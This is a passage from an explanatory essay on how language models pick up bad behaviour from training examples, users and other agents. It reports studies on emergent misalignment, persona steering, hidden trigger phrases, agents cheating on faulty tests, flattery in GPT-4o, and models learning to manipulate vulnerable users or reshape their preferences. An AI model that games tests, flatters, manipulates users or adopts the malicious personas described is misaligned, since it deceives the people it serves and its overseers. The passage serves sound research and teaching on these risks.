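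Russell's machine learns a bad person's preferences without adopting them, but training a language model to predict text gives it no such protection. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who say that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxic language in the kind of web text models learn from, and concluded that it probably enables them to produce toxic language even when nobody prompts them to. Further training made this less common, but the models could still produce toxic continuations of prompts.

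A language model has to tell writers apart to predict their text, because a villain's next line differs from a nurse's. Pretraining therefore gives the model some knowledge of many kinds of people. Fine-tuning affects which of them it sounds like, and a few thousand bad examples can change that in ways the examples' designers didn't expect.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests were ordinary and didn't mention security, and each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, which the original model rarely did.

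Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful. Some said that AI should enslave humans, some gave illegal advice and some praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither training on secure code nor training a model to stop refusing harmful requests had a similar effect. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

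Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because these might bring out bad answers, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The rate also depends on the form of the question. When they asked for answers as Python code, which resembles the training examples, the rate rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had given no harmful answers before.

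Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that it doesn't depend on safety training. Some had suspected that it did, because safety training might teach a model to represent good and bad conduct so clearly that a small change could swap them. The pretrained model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put the questions inside a programming task, and they sometimes found it hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code.

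### The same code for a legitimate purpose

In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for code with security flaws, for example to use in teaching. The model trained on these examples did not show similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that misalignment depends on "the perceived intent of the assistant" in the training examples and not just on their content.

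The request could matter so much because it changes how strongly a flaw indicates malice. Suppose that a well-meaning assistant slips an unrequested flaw into code 5% of the time, and a malicious assistant does so 90% of the time. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 18. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against malice, three such examples bring them to about 6 to 1 in favour, because 18³ = 5,832. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so all 6,000 examples would leave the odds unchanged.

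Nobody programmed this calculation into GPT-4o, and the control result also has a less interesting explanation. When every prompt asks for flaws, training may teach the model to write flawed code on request without changing how it behaves otherwise. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because in both, the request accounts for the flaw and there is little else to learn from it.

If the fine-tuned models did learn a motive from the examples, it was malice, which is the wrong motive for many real programmers. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and they could have written the same 6,000 answers. This is the same problem as telling the malicious Ann from the mistaken Ann.

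*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which looks more like an honest mistake, caused slightly more misalignment than comically wrong advice.

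However, GPT-4o had written these wrong answers itself, on instruction, before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. When they fine-tuned on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Ordinary human error may therefore be less dangerous to imitate than these experiments suggest. Betley and colleagues note that most work on the effect uses at least partly synthetic data.

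### Villains learned from text

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters, or *personas*, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who are more likely to give it, because this makes the training examples easier to predict. The model then shows more of those characters' other habits too. For example, a model that learns to imitate a crook from bad advice about car brakes will also give dishonest advice about money.

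Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each a direction in which the activity can move. It produced 2.1 million features. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested them by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

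Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues call the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the tests found no misaligned answers at that level. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

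The misalignment is easy to reverse, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly strengthens a character the model already has. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated health examples seem to have removed the general malice without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code that caused it.

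Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models whose weights are public. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So a model may learn what malice looks like less from malicious people than from authors who write about them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Vetter and colleagues also found that a question-and-answer format, or phrasing typical of language models, seems important for turning these features into bad behaviour. That would fit the weaker results with human writing.

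Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of evil personas is misleading. They took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such trend.

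They also rewrote the training data without changing its content. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when it was written as computer functions. On average, data written as code had about half the effect of the same data written as advice. They found no single direction for misalignment in the models' activity. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Subtracting the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it *more* misaligned.

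This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the whole model with a villain. It doesn't rule out a villainous character that is strong on prompts like the training data and fades as prompts become less similar. Similarity to the training data predicts where the harm will appear, but it doesn't explain why the harmful answers express contempt for people when the training data contained only bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues' steering results suggest an explanation, at least for GPT-4o.

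One dataset is hard to explain on either account. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned, while a version trained on popular tastes did not. These tastes are harmless, so the model can't have been generalising from harm in the examples. The researchers suggest that the examples still come across as malign, but odd taste is weak evidence of malice in a person.

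### An instruction that accounts for the bad example

If a request for insecure code prevents the wider damage, developers could add such a request to data that lacks one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin each training example with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They leave the bad answers unchanged, train the model on them, and then test it without the instruction.

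In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained in the usual way learned both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before each training example, the model answered in English at test time and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

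Tan and colleagues explain this by saying that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Training raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change how it writes in general.

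The same approach greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", worked for models trained on insecure code, on answers that cheat on their task, and on the unpopular tastes. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the instruction's content matters, not just its presence. Tan and colleagues think the teaching purpose in the control experiment worked the same way, as an accidental inoculation.

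Inoculation stopped training on insecure code from making the models generally malicious, but they still wrote insecure code, even without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because their instruction described the malice and not the code.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning the bad acts themselves. In one test, they trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated, passing the one test shown in the prompt without solving the problem. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the trained model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model became better at solving problems than it had been before training.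 It could still learn the grammar of the programming language from the cheating answers, much as Kim and colleagues' program learned something useful from each incompetent demonstrator.

The method also reduced flattery and abuse. For flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained models on mathematics exercises in which the user was always right, so the models learned to agree with wrong answers too. For abuse, they trained models on persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. Instructing the model during training to write "a very mean and disrespectful response" made its later replies less harassing, and a milder instruction helped less. In general, the better an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

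Small changes in wording can have surprisingly large effects. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the bad behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refuses, and that telling the model to play a villainous adviser works better. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that longer training weakens the protection.

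Inoculated models can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an inoculated model could still give misaligned answers after a short instruction about the security of its code, even though the instruction didn't mention malice. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to comply with requests to misbehave. Both groups tested the method only with imitation learning, though Tan and colleagues cite parallel work in which it also helped with reinforcement learning.

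Inoculation, like marking a demonstrator's failed runs as failures, requires somebody to know what is wrong with the examples, though they may not need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 pieces of secure code with 6,000 insecure pieces whose prompts contained a hidden trigger phrase, as a saboteur might. One general instruction, describing an assistant that turns evil when an unusual phrase appears, largely disabled the trigger without identifying the phrase or the poisoned examples. But the person who wrote the instruction knew what sort of sabotage to expect.

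### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Developers often try to remove toxic text before pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still helps when models are corrected after pretraining. They trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the share of these posts from 0% to 25% of the total.

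They reasoned that a model has more concepts to represent than separate directions to represent them in, so concepts have to share directions. A rare concept ends up sharing with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages them too. More examples of toxicity should make its representation more distinct and therefore easier to find and suppress. In line with this, simple classifiers that read the model's activity were better at recognising toxic text when the model's training data had included 4chan.

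They then tried to make the models less toxic in several ways. One was an instruction to be respectful, and two were common forms of further training. They also used steering, shifting the model's activity away from toxicity in the 30 places where a classifier had detected it best. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, from 0 to 100:

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
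|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic, often by a lot, with any of the corrections. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did not, and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. The benefit from steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, then declined.

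These are small models, and toxicity here means rude or abusive wording, as scored by an automatic tool. Someone who wants to deceive or exploit people can be polite, so the result may not apply to malice. It supports one part of Russell's case, since a model trained on examples of bad conduct can be better at avoiding it. But the improvement depends on a later correction, and people had to label text as toxic before the classifiers could find it.

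*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text improved a model's alignment more than only removing discussion of misaligned ones. Many of these documents describe an AI system that considers a bad action and decides against it, so they contain both the bad example and a judgement on it. Removing bad text is also an unreliable safeguard, because *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that harmful training data can pass screening.

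### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also pick up bad behaviour without training, from examples they come across while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

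In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The following results are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about four-fifths of the agents:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
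| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contained a cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheated | 44% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheated | 2% |

The agents wrote their own code, so they were adopting a teammate's approach and not just copying text. The cheat appealed partly because they could use it to pass a test that honest work always failed. But the label also mattered, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, with the code unchanged. Without an example to follow, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that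 had an empty record and no such sentence.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. If so, they take the label as evidence of what the people in charge really want, and give it more weight than the written rule. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour is supposed to use such evidence, but here the evidence came from a faulty automatic check.

A warning from an honest agent worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat had been accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

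Results varied widely between models. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no cheat, and 86% did when it held one accepted cheat. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So seeing an accepted cheat doesn't lead every model to cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

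It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The 70% comes from agents that were given the new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so a developer could remove the habit by starting a new conversation, unless the cheats had been saved to a shared memory or included in a later model's training data.

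### Inferring a reward instead of imitating

Since imitation causes so many of these problems, an obvious remedy is to infer what demonstrators want and have the language model work from that. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies IRL to language models, using examples of expert answers to teach them to reason.

A single model learns two roles. As a writer, it reasons about a question and produces an answer. As a critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the writer earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The critic's judgements thus serve as the inferred reward function. The expert answers contain no reasoning, so the writer has to work out for itself the reasoning that leads to answers of that quality.

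This worked better than fine-tuning on the expert answers and other methods that don't need automatic checking of answers. Accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative on a number puzzle and 8.2 points higher on harder mathematics. In poetry, the model's win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher.

But all the demonstrators were good ones, and Cai and colleagues do not test whether their method reduces the copying of bad behaviour. Its design gives little reason to expect that it would. In their derivation, a model that has fully adapted to a reward function gives an answer with

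probability proportional to (original model's probability) × exp(reward ÷ c)

where c sets how closely it must stay to the original model. They look for the reward function that makes the experts' answers as likely as possible under this formula. That is the goal of imitation, reached by another route. If the experts were crooks, the critic would learn to recognise crooked answers and reward the writer for producing them.

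Kim and colleagues' test with arithmetic tools comes closer, because the demonstrators made mistakes and the inferred reward still tended to favour correct answers. But it compared two ways of inferring a reward and included no malicious demonstrators.

Bad rewards can make a model misaligned even when it has no bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The model learned only from the scores for its own answers, and it became broadly misaligned too. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy" character.

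## Deployed systems that learn from their users and may change them

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the bad examples and knew what was wrong with them. A company whose product learns from the public has less control over the examples, because some users will want the product to behave badly.

### Hostile users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

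In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's offensive tweets and said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". It also reports that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive messages of its own. A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything, so Tay may not have learned some of the abuse it posted. Either way, it had too little protection against people who deliberately fed it abuse.

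Meta expected hostile users when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), explains that the model did not update during conversations. Meta collected them and planned to retrain the model on them in large batches, which gave researchers a chance to filter out the abuse first.

To develop such a filter, Ju, Xu and colleagues built a test in which they knew who was lying (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). Each simulated user contributed about ten messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A small classifier had to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 of these labelled messages.

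The filter estimates trust by checking users against each other. It splits the messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one part, and compares the classifier's predictions for that part with the users' labels. It then repeats this for every part. One disagreement could easily be the classifier's mistake, but a user whose labels are usually at odds with its predictions is probably a troll. One version of the filter gives each message a score:

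score = α × fit of this label + (1 − α) × average fit of the same user's other labels

Here the fit of a label is the probability that the classifier gives it, and α is the weight given to the message itself. Suppose a label has a fit of 0.4, which is slightly suspicious, and α is 0.5. If the user's other labels have an average fit of 0.9, the score is 0.65. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.3. A filter that drops everything below 0.5 would keep the message in the first case and discard it in the second.

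The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on new messages:

| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% |
| Helpers and trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Filter that judges each message separately | 19% |
| Filter that uses the score above | 15% |
| Filter that drops the worst users, then doubtful messages from the rest | 12% |
| Perfect removal of the trolls' data | 8% |

The filter depends on the honest labels outnumbering the false ones. In this test, 60% of the labels were correct, so a classifier trained on all of them was right more often than not. If most labels had been false, the classifier would have learned to reproduce the trolls' labels, and the filter would have rated the helpers as untrustworthy.

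The filters also failed against a subtler kind of troll, who wrote only disguised abuse and labelled all of it safe. Without a filter, the error was 21%. No filter reduced it, and those that took account of users' records raised it to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues consider this case realistic. They suggest the filters failed partly because nobody had labelled any abuse of this kind correctly, so the classifier had no correct examples to offset the trolls' labels.

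They also tried the approach on 527 messages, judged good or bad by paid raters, that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Again, a filter that used a person's other messages as well identified bad messages more accurately than one that used each message alone.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then used the conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of the participants had held hostile conversations or sent toxic messages. User feedback wasn't always reliable either. When users flagged a reply as inappropriate, paid raters considered it good 46% of the time.

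Xu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on both the raters' judgements and the users' feedback, and used it to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% of the old one's. Much of the improvement probably came from the paid raters' judgements, so this result doesn't show how well a system could learn from its users alone. The hostile conversations also helped, because the chatbot could practise answering hostile people, much as a robot can learn what to avoid from labelled failures.

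ChatGPT belongs to a later generation of chatbots than Tay and BlenderBot 3, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates it. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, which they show with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before a release, OpenAI also tries the new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how much they use it. This process doesn't treat a user's insults as examples to copy, so a repeat of Tay is less likely, but it does rely on people approving of the right things.

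### Users who reward flattery

Ratings can mislead even when they are sincere. A user who enjoys a compliment and clicks the thumbs-up teaches the model to flatter. People who know they are training an AI may also act differently, as in the ultimatum game, and some may misreport their preferences to get their way.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

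The update had introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including ones to the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The scores depend on how much weight the users' ratings get:

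| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Once the weight passes one third, training favours flattery, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company was using people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to miss a fault caused by training for approval. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and block a release over this kind of concern even if users like the new model.

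A troll filter would not have helped, because it flags people whose feedback conflicts with everyone else's, and people who enjoy flattery agree with each other. If they are the majority, the filter may even discard feedback from the few who object.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Flattery would do limited harm if people recognised it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery from AI affects how people treat each other.

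They first measured how common flattery was in 11 language models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one question from the study, asked by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

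Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who received the flattering answers differed from those who received critical ones:

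| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, human-like or machine-like style (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant things like participants apologising or changing some of their own behaviour. The 10% drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect.

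The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, and these intentions may have faded.

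Even so, the results are worrying for training machines on people's approval. People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. Training on their ratings would therefore favour the answers that made them less willing to apologise. If a machine later estimated how much these people cared about others, its estimate would be lower than before, and it might not account for flattery as a partial cause.

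Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this targeting. Since the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often such targeting happens in real products.

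### Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

Flattery gives people something they already like. Over a longer period, a system can also earn more reward by changing what they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the example of Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories.

Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one gives him a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives him +100. If the system shows him nothing of the kind, he stays as he is and the reward is 0. Over H steps, the total reward from showing him conspiracy theories every time is

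−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Its reward doesn't have to favour conspiracy theories for this to happen, because Bob is easier to please once he is converted.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, no matter how much reward it loses at first.

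Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob but not everyone. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the site less later, so a short-sighted system will choose it when a far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

Russell proposes a different remedy, in which the machine treats a person's rating as evidence of what they want, not as the reward itself. The machine should aim to maximise the person's *original* reward function. Under Bob's original function, ten conspiracy theories are worth −1,000, however much he enjoys them after he has been changed. Changing him would not help the machine achieve its goal, so it does not try to.

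Treating ratings as evidence could also reduce flattery, but only if the machine's model of people accounts for why they approve of things. People give high ratings to almost any compliment, so a machine whose model included this tendency would learn little from a thumbs-up, whereas one using the ordinary noisy-choice model would infer that people value compliments very highly.

### Which version of a person should count

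A more basic objection to Russell's remedy is that people often have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, give the example of Bob, who is a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences. The machine will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he begins to lose interest, its best plan is to draw him back in. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient with unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again later may not help, because someone like Bob would say he wants to stay as he is.

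The remedy doesn't always stop the machine from changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He hasn't pursued it, and he would hate the life if he did. A machine that maximises his original reward function will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is now unhappy at every step. Fulfilling his ambition changes his preferences, although changing them is not the machine's objective.

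Always following a person's current wishes isn't obviously better. Suppose a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, and weeks later she asks it to order a burger. If the assistant orders it, it ignores the request she made to protect herself from such wishes, but if it refuses, it prevents her from changing her mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a machine could use:

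| Standard | How the machine judges its actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By what the person wants at the end | It pays even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | By what the person wanted at the start | The person can't grow, and may be miserable |
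| Natural shifts | By what the person would have wanted at each moment without the machine | The machine can't help people improve on that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By what the person wants at each moment, but without changing how their wants develop | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the next step only | It still allows clickbait and makes the machine less capable |
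| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| Unambiguous desirability | By whether every version of the person would prefer it to having no machine | Often only doing nothing passes |

Existing systems resemble some of the riskier standards. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are close to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF partly resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have charmed or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models flatter and sometimes deceive.

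The last standard in the table is their own proposal. Let θ stand for any set of preferences that the person could come to have. A plan passes if

value of the plan under θ ≥ value of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

Among the plans that pass, the machine picks one for which no other passing plan would be better for one version of the person and worse for none. This allows some influence. A language tutor, for example, could change a student's tastes in books if the student would be glad of the lessons both before and after. But in Bob's case the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory, so the machine has to do nothing. Any possible version of a person can veto a plan, even an unreasonable version that the person is unlikely to become.

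A designer can't identify bad influence from the rewards alone. Suppose that Bob's system encourages him to take up running instead. He hates the first run and loves all the others, so the rewards are again −100 and then +100 each time. Many people would be grateful for that push, but the calculation is the same as for the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs a view about which ways of changing someone are legitimate. As with ill will, the designer can't get that view from the record of what Bob chose.

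These deliberately simple examples show that each standard can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine already knows every set of preferences a person might have, so real systems would face additional difficulties. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of which wishes should count, to help friends and children whose wishes change. An assistant might also reach acceptable compromises, but its designer would have to care about more than keeping users satisfied.

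### Knowing what people want and knowing their weaknesses

A system can also profit at people's expense by exploiting their mistakes, without changing their preferences. Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, studied this risk with Rebecca Gorman in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022). They simulate a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and receives a reward whenever the user watches to the end.

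Each video has five features that relate to what people value, such as its story, and five that relate to their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Each user has a matching set of ten numbers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's values, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then

probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

benefit to the user from watching = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

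Tricks make people more likely to watch but do them no good. The benefit is negative when Δ_R² is above 0.1, because the user could have spent the time on something better.

Suppose one video fits a user's values well (Δ_R² = 0.05) but uses few tricks that work on them (Δ_p² = 0.7). The chance that they finish it is exp(−0.75), or 47%, and watching it is worth 5. Another video fits their values less well (Δ_R² = 0.15) but uses tricks that work well on them (Δ_p² = 0.1). The chance that they finish this one is 78%, and watching it is worth −5. A system that maximises completed views will recommend the second video.

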